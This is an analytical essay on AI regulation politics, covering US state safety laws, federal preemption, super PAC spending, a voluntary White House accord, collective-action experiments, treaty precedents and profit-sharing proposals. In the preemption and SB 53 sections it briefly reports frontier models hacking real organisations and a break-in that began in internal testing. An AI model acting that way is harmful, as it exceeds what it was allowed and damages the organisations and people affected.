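Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $200 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $3.3 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the country would be better off with the law. But each company would profit from spending anything up to $200 million a year to stop it, while a citizen who spent an afternoon reading the bill would give up more than $10 worth of time. As a result, legislators would hear almost entirely from the companies.

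In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used reasoning similar to Olson's theory of groups to predict what kinds of law governments pass. He expected a small group, such as an industry seeking a tax break, to quietly get laws that benefit it at a small cost to everyone else. If a law would benefit everyone a little but impose its costs on a few people, as most safety rules do, he expected it to fail unless someone roused the public.

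A scandal can help the larger group. In 1962 senators weakened a bill that would have required American drug companies to prove that their products worked. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and both chambers passed a stronger bill with no votes against it. An election can also help the larger group, because voting takes little effort and candidates have a reason to point out losses that voters have not noticed.

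Sometimes a rival industry funds the campaign for a regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on principle, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. People who trust Anthropic think it supports AI regulation on principle, as the Baptists did, while people who suspect regulatory capture think it wants to restrict its competitors, as the bootleggers did.

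### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have put large costs on very few companies. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut each model down and undergo an outside audit every year. A violation that caused harm could have cost a company up to 10 percent of what it spent on computing power to train the model.

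OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but its opponents only had to persuade Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

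Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was more modest from the start. According to a California Legislature analysis, its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, and two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that the act contains neither the "kill switch" nor the outside audits of earlier proposals.

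Amendments weakened SB 53 further before it passed. Two California Legislature analyses, one from the State Assembly, list the changes. New York later made similar changes to its RAISE Act.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 53: protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| SB 53: risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
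| SB 53: incidents that companies must report | Some that caused no harm | Fewer of these |
| RAISE: largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE: who has the main duties | Developers that spend over $100 million on computing power | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

A $1 million fine will not deter a company that sells $50 billion a year, because it is only 0.002 percent of sales. Bad publicity or a later lawsuit might. Removing contractors from the whistleblower rules leaves out many of the people who label data and test models, who are also the easiest to dismiss. The secrecy over internal models matters for loss of control because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

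The public will not see individual incident reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, and from 2027 a state office will publish only anonymous totals, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The sponsors of SB 53 won a provision for people who lack access to large computers, which creates a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster has not been designed yet, and the group's first task is to deliver a report on its design and funding by January 2027. The law's transparency rules are already in force, and companies have had to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026.

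### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and this bill also changed most after it reached the governor. Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's text replaced much of the bill's, though several original provisions survived. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

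Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's stated reason, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That may justify clearer definitions, but cutting a fine by 90 percent does not make a law more specific. The firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that she wanted a flat penalty of $1 million. She got that figure for a first violation, while legislators got $3 million for later ones.

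The move to a revenue test, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, protects start-ups from fixed costs that large companies barely notice. But it also means that an investor-funded company with no products to sell could train a dangerous model and still have only the lighter duties.

Both laws have a second gap because they apply to "frontier models", which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's disclosure showed that a threshold at that level misses some models that advance the frontier, so the main safety duties may not apply to them unless legislators update the definition.

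Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, a duty that California had dropped. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois may have been more willing to require audits because no leading AI company has its headquarters there. It has much less to lose than California, whose governor has to consider what happens if the state's richest taxpayers leave. The Hugging Face break-in probably came too late to explain the law, because Illinois legislators normally finish their session in May.

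| Law | Main duties | Outside audits | Exempt, or under lighter rules | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plan, means of shutdown, liability for harm | Yearly | Models that cost less than $100 million to train | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | None | Developers with less than $500 million in revenue | In force January 2026 |
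| RAISE (New York) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less | In force January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to the other two, with audits | Yearly from 2028 | Smaller developers, from the audits | In force January 2027 |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The legislators behind the three that passed, which are the strongest state laws, do not think they are enough. In September 2026 they asked frontier companies to agree immediately on a voluntary pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

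### Should federal law override the states?

Many AI companies want a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. They argue that they cannot follow fifty sets of rules for a model sold in fifty states, and that small companies would struggle most. This argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for frontier safety rules, where New York largely copied California's law. Governor Newsom called that law, SB 53, a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California also accepts the case for uniform rules within its borders, since SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier models.

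Opponents reply that Congress has not passed its own safety rules. If it cancelled the state laws first, companies would have no safety rules to follow and little reason to help write new ones.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws have had to offer more with each attempt. In July 2025 they offered the states almost nothing and lost 99 to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025) but failed. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the next draft, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected within days (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety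 group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

By September, Senate negotiators were offering a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, still in exchange for an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The override is a kind of side payment, a benefit offered to a party for joining an agreement. Companies might accept a regulator that can block their models if they no longer have to deal with fifty state legislatures.

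Whether the public should accept the deal depends on how strong the federal rules are and how long the override lasts. A permanent override in return for rules that a later president could stop enforcing would be a bad deal. A three-year override that ended automatically would be less risky, though three years is a long time in AI.

The summer's incidents put pressure on Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" after models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked real organisations (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. But by early December Congress had not enacted either draft. The thalidomide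 scandal helped pass a bill that senators had already debated for years, whereas in 2026 legislators still disagreed about the basic terms.

### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

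Leading the Future raised its money much as Olson would have expected. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. A few donors with so much at stake don't need to persuade thousands of others to contribute. Public First also depends on a few large backers, so the contest was between two concentrated interests rather than between an industry and the general public.

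AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the industry's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators who push them. If Bores lost, other legislators might decide not to pursue AI bills.

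Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore removed one opponent without gaining an ally. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its rival, so the result is poor evidence that money decides such races.

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published before polling day, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most expensive of these was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a committee that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

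Public First did not do especially well either. In Florida's 25th District, it spent about $857,000 on a Republican challenger, while Leading the Future backed the Democratic incumbent, who won. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that crypto and AI committees together spent $250 million, and that most of the money that could have made a difference went to candidates who lost.

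Democrats won control of Congress, so any committee that backed Republicans in close races was likely to see many of them lose. AI money was not enough to get these candidates elected, but the results do not show that voters rejected them because of AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, does think anger over data centres helped the Democrats in some important races.

The money may still influence less visible decisions, such as a legislative committee's vote on an amendment, which most voters follow far less closely than an election. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. The 2026 results make Leading the Future less frightening, but it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to threaten several primary candidates in 2028.

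### Why data centres lost at the ballot

US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The measures were spread across ten states, and their supporters wanted lower electricity bills and more local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Activists tend to organise such votes where opposition is already strong, so the results do not measure national opinion.

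The theory of concentrated costs explains much of this result. A data centre's profits go to shareholders around the world, and its customers could be anywhere, but its noise and fumes affect a few thousand neighbours. Unusually, ordinary residents each have a lot to lose, and they live close enough to organise. Many also had experience of campaigning. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the votes partly to a campaign that Black environmental organisers had fought for years.

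Texas is a harder case for the theory that voters overlook small, widely shared costs. The state exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). That is only about $105 per Texan. But James Talarico promised to end the exemption and won a Senate seat, and Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium on data centres, won the governorship. The tax break was easy to campaign against once people could see what the money might have paid for. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had connected it with the closure of their schools.

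Local limits on data centers restrain AI only indirectly. A company that one town refuses can build in another, perhaps one where residents have less influence. If enough places refuse, electricity and land will become scarcer and development may slow, but nobody designed these limits to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A town's ban also applies to a hospital's servers much as it does to a cluster training a dangerous model.

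### The White House Accord as a bargain

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election and with no federal AI law expected soon, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal monitoring, technical controls, outside audits and board oversight, but at first set no dates.

The dates came on 3 December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

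| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that those safeguards must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

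The administration and the companies both benefited while giving up very little. The administration could tell worried voters that it had acted, without asking Congress for a law or slowing American companies. The companies could show that they were behaving responsibly and had a new argument against stricter rules. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so an auditor would add little to their burden. Nvidia's signature also suggests that the promises require little of the companies, since its chief executive had opposed pacing only weeks earlier.

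The accord gives the companies a lot of freedom in how they keep these promises. The board committee need only "aim" to meet. The accord also sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings for two years and still have met the deadline.

The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so breaking a promise carries no set penalty. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a case for deceiving consumers. One that openly withdrew would probably face only criticism and the president's anger. That anger could still hurt the company, because the government buys AI, controls chip exports and took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. But these punishments depend more on the president's mood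 than on whether a model is safe.

The accord could become more useful if the government makes it binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. Companies that had already hired auditors would then have less reason to resist a law requiring auditors, and some reason to want their rivals to pay for them too. But legislators may feel the accord has already dealt with the problem.

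### Do rules on catastrophe move faster than rules on work?

Rules on catastrophic risk seem to have gone much further than rules on wages or ownership. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, but no state has passed a comparable law that gives displaced workers a share of AI's profits or a say in who owns it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, treated the two kinds of rule differently. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill. It would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to tell workers when they used such software. Newsom objected that the bill would burden businesses using even harmless tools.

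The European Union has made a similar choice. Its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, and European lawmakers agreed in 2026. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. Lawmakers granted most of that pause for high-risk uses but did not delay the rules for general models.

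The number of businesses affected helps explain these decisions. SB 53's main duties apply to perhaps half a dozen companies, while SB 7 would have affected every employer in California that used such software. Europe's high-risk rules affect banks and employers in every member state, but its rules for the most powerful models mainly affect American developers. A law that burdens only AI companies has fewer opponents, and one or two of those companies may support it. Business owners can also benefit from a law that prevents a catastrophe, because they could die in one, whereas higher wages come partly out of their profits.

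Cost is probably even more important. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual sales would spend $20 million a year to publish a safety framework and report incidents. A 1 percent levy on sales to support displaced workers would cost it $500 million a year, so the company would fight the levy much harder, even if it thought unemployment was the more serious problem.

Expensive rules to prevent AI catastrophes have not passed either. SB 1047 failed, and so far Congress has not adopted Amodei's speed limit. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Companies would make an enormous sacrifice under the bill and get nothing in return. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, Trump could veto it, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In November Casar said his priority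 for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would leave most existing products alone and might attract more votes.

The laws that pass tend to be those that cost businesses little, and so far more of these have concerned catastrophic risks. Workers have also won laws when they were well organised and asked for something that cost most businesses little. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws sought by the actors' union that restrict the use of digital replicas of performers. Film studios found the rules acceptable, and most other employers in the state had no reason to oppose them.

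## Does inequality prevent agreement, and what has overcome it?

Unlike citizens bound by a domestic law, states can refuse a treaty they dislike, so an international agreement on AI must be worth joining for every state whose help it needs. Those states differ greatly in wealth, technology and exposure to AI risk.

### Two theories of inequality

According to Olson's theory, inequality can help collective action because one rich party may gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. In a rival theory, inequality hurts it because unequal parties disagree about what a fair share is.

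Inequality can hinder collective action, but it can also help. Suppose a safety programme costs 60 and is worth 80 to a rich country and 20 to a poor one. The rich country gains even if it pays the full cost. If the programme were instead worth 50 to each country, neither would gain by paying for it alone, and each would wait for the other to pay.

Now suppose the programme costs 90, so neither country would pay for it alone. Both gain if the poor country pays more than 10 and less than 20, and the rich one pays the rest. But the rich country may think it fair to split the bill equally, at 45 each, which is more than the programme is worth to the poor country. The poor country may think the rich one should pay the whole 90 because it caused the danger. If either insists, there will be no programme. Two equal countries would probably have agreed on 45 each without much argument.

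### The collective-risk game

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, an experiment on shared disasters. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120 in total, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise they risked losing all of it, and the chance of loss varied between groups.

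| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What each keeps if all pay €20 | What each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 90 percent, paying was worth five times as much as not paying, and half the groups still failed. Each student had to believe that the others would pay enough, since money given to a failing group was wasted. All the students in this experiment started with equal wealth.

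### Unequal players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality to the game. They kept the groups of six, the starting €40 each and the €120 target, and set the chance of loss at 50 percent. A computer made the first three rounds of payments. In equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing for themselves, the poor ones had €28 and the rich ones €40. This imitates climate change, where rich countries have already used more of the atmosphere. In half the groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay.

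| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

The payoffs help explain why unequal groups struggled. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody paid, the rich could expect €20 and the poor €14, so all the gains from equal payments would go to the rich. If instead the rich paid €3 a round and the poor €1, the rich would end with €19 and the poor with €21. The rich would then have €1 less than they could expect if nobody paid, but a slightly smaller transfer would leave everyone better off.

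Successful groups found such a division, and their rich players contributed more from the start. In the first free round, rich players paid €3.17 on average in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Over the whole game, rich and poor players in successful groups paid about €20 each, while in failing groups the poor paid €18.17 and the rich €12.83. Afterwards, 90 percent of poor players but 62 percent of rich players agreed that the rich should have paid more in the free rounds.

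With only ten groups per condition, a gap as large as 5 against 2 would occur by chance about a third of the time if inequality had no effect. The evidence that early payments by the rich are linked to success is much stronger.

Later experiments found that unequal groups can succeed at the expense of the poor. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) formed groups of four, with two players given £20 each and two given £10. Each group had to raise £30 or face a 50 percent chance of losing the money its members had left. Between 75 and 90 percent of groups succeeded, depending on whether players' wealth came from effort, luck or an unknown mixture of the two. The poor gave 62 percent of their money and the rich 48 percent, so success made the groups more unequal. Before the game, players had said on average that it would be fair for the rich to give £7.50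 each and the poor £4.04, which would have raised only about £23 of the £30 needed.

In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, endowments ranged from €20 to €60, and the poorer players again made the greater effort. The poor were less forgiving in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, perhaps because the computer had already made them pay while the rich paid nothing. Malthouse and colleagues did not test any equal groups for comparison, so their high success rates do not show that inequality is harmless.

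### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players knew exactly how much they had to raise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they do not. The 400 students played in groups of ten, and each had €11 to spend and €20 in reserve. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The students could make proposals and pledges before buying.

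When the target was 150 chips, a fair share of 15 cost €6. If everyone else had bought their share, a player who bought one fewer expensive chip would save €0.95 and lose €15. Of the 20 groups that knew the target, 18 reached it. These included all ten groups for which the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

Other groups knew only that the target lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, an extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also received the usual 5 cents. A €1 chip therefore returned 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the ten players together. The uncertainty turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and all 20 groups suffered the disaster.

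Talking did not help the groups that did not know the target. They proposed higher totals than the groups that knew it, but bought only about half as many chips. Around four fifths of their players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent of players who knew the target bought at least as many as they had pledged. A pledge without a penalty seems to work when keeping it is already in a player's interest.

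By the same arithmetic, a player gains from buying an expensive chip only if the range of possible targets is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the range was 20 chips wide, but four in ten groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

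Better information may help even if it arrives late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied groups of six in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Nine in ten groups raised $120 when they knew this was the target, but only three in ten did when the target could be anything up to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–$132, seven in ten raised $120, though only two in ten raised the $132 that would have guaranteed meeting the target. With so few groups, the improvement could be due to chance.

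### From students to states and companies

We can infer almost nothing about the chance of an AI treaty from the success rates in these games. The students played for pocket money, and a player did not win a prize if the others held back. In an AI race, a rival's restraint is a chance to get ahead, so the games are probably too optimistic on this point. The games also exposed everyone to the same chance of disaster, whereas a leader may expect other people to suffer most of the harm. However, states can pay a reluctant partner, inspect it or refuse to trade with it, which the students could not do.

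The reasons groups failed are more likely to carry over, because they depend on incentives. A finance ministry that gets back 20 cents for every euro it contributes has the same reason as a student to keep its money. Nobody knows what level of AI capability would lead to a loss of control, and experts' estimates vary far more than the ranges that led the student groups to fail. Research that narrowed these estimates could therefore make agreement easier, but narrowing them slightly may achieve nothing.

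Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everyone knows where a catastrophe begins and avoiding it is clearly worthwhile, the threat alone is enough to enforce a treaty. When they don't know where it begins, the treaty has to supply its own rewards and penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol as an example of such a treaty.

### The Montreal Protocol

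Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to stop using them. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, while China and India were just beginning to supply their people with refrigerators and at first refused to join.

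The treaty gave poorer countries three reasons to join. First, developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to meet each target. Second, in 1990 governments added a fund that pays the extra cost of converting factories. This side payment began at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined, which both did within two years. Third, rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group.

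The third way was to penalize countries that stayed out of the treaty. Members stopped trading CFCs with them, and later stopped buying their refrigerators and other products containing the chemicals. This hardly mattered when few countries belonged, but once most of the world had joined, a country that stayed out lost more in trade than it saved by free riding. The trade rules turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wanted to join if the others did.

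Industry first resisted limits on CFCs and then supported them. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986. It could develop substitutes and sell them at higher prices, and it feared losing business to foreign competitors if only the United States had rules. The US government also had an unusually strong reason to act. It estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and, by preventing skin cancer and other harm, bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part.

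Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped using about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty covers. Some countries or companies cheated. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a less equal bargain. It lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, and requires all other members not to acquire them. In return, these members have a right to civil nuclear technology, with help from those that have it. The five also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. International inspectors check that the other members do not turn civil material into bombs.

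President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026, nine did. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have built a bomb anyway, many had American or Soviet protection, and each gained if its neighbours had no bomb either. The treaty's offer of civil nuclear technology was therefore probably not the main reason so few countries have the bomb. When South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s, the United States, on which both depended for defence, pressed them to stop.

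Sharing civil nuclear technology also carried the risk that it would be used to make weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India despite its weapons. Countries that had given up weapons to get such trade could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

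Their larger grievance is over disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons, and the treaty sets no deadline for doing so. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

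Timing explains part of the difference between the two bargains. Poor countries received money under the Montreal Protocol as they converted their factories. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members immediately gave up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for later disarmament by the nuclear-armed members, which remains undone.

### Which conditions does AI share?

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Frontier AI in 2026 |
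|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad, and growing | Broad | Weak |
| A good substitute | Yes, within years | For some, an ally's protection | None |
| Ways to detect cheating | Measurements of the air | Inspections of nuclear material | Good only for large data centres |
| Penalties for staying out | Trade bans | Sanctions and loss of technology | Loss of chips and models |
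| Restraint by the leaders | They cut first | A promise without a deadline | Some voluntary steps |

The greatest difference between AI and the CFCs restricted by the Montreal Protocol is probably that AI has no substitute. Refrigerators work as well without CFCs, but a less capable AI model is a worse product and perhaps a weaker weapon. Companies might still have an opportunity like DuPont's to gain from regulation if a law required safety tests that they could pass and their rivals could not, though regulatory capture would also begin this way.

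Trade penalties suit AI better. A country that needs American chips or Chinese models has a strong reason to accept conditions on their use. But neither the United States nor China can use this threat to make the other join, since each already restricts what it sells to the other. An arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the two leaders restrain everybody else, is therefore easier to imagine, but it would do little about the danger from the leaders' own systems.

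### Can a share of the prize slow a race?

In the earlier example of a race between two states, the winner got 1 and the loser got nothing. If the winner has to give the loser 0.2, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. Each state would then pause, whatever its rival did, if the harm from a disaster exceeded 1.5 times the value of the prize. Without the transfer, the harm had to exceed 2.83 times that value. A believable promise to share could therefore lead both states to pause instead of racing, even if the technology were no safer.

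A promise to share the winner's gains has to benefit the rival in the race. A payment to American citizens or to poor countries may be fair, and may win votes for an agreement, but it gives China no reason to slow down. The rival must also believe the promise. A winner with overwhelming power could refuse to pay, so others can count on its promise only as long as they can punish it for breaking it. If they could still reduce the winner's gains by 5 percent, a purely selfish winner would pay up to 5 percent and no more.

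*Democratising AI* (2023) gives two further reasons to share profits: to ease the burden of lost jobs and to compensate people whose work AI companies used as training data. The main proposals differ a good deal in whom they would pay and how long payments are likely to last.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Why the payer might agree | Would it survive a change in power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
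| Windfall clause | Companies with enormous profits | People anywhere, through a fund | It costs little while such profits seem unlikely | Only while courts can enforce it |
| Token tax | AI companies, and customers through higher prices | The country where the customer lives | To keep selling there | While the country can still shut the company out |
| Public stake | Existing shareholders | Residents of the company's home country | A law compels them | Better than a promise, though a later government could sell it |
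| Access to AI | Leading states and companies | Partner countries | Partners offer inspections, minerals or restraint | Remote access may not, but downloaded models would |

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The payments rise with a company's profits as a share of the world's annual output:

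| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits. In a $120 trillion economy, a company would owe nothing until it made $120 billion a year, and one that made $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion.

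A company might sign because the promise is cheap and would win goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1 percent chance of such a windfall would face an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American law would allow the promise, because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company makes the promise.

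Timing matters because if the chance of a windfall rises from 1 to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to about $13 billion and shareholders will object much more strongly. The companies most likely to owe money now have the most reason not to sign.

One objection is that governments should simply tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax may be better, but reply that a clause needs only a company's consent and can send money across borders. They say careful drafting can close loopholes, but admit that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks it.

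OpenAI's history shows that a company's promise to share distant profits may not last. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, six years later, it dropped the cap in a restructuring that gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company. The non-profit may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and worse if there is a windfall.

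### Token taxes

A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and companies often charge by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax on tokens at the point of sale. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged a customer in Kenya $20 a month would owe Kenya $2 a month. Taxes on profits often miss such sales because the company can record its profits in another country. The customer might pay part of the token tax through a higher price.

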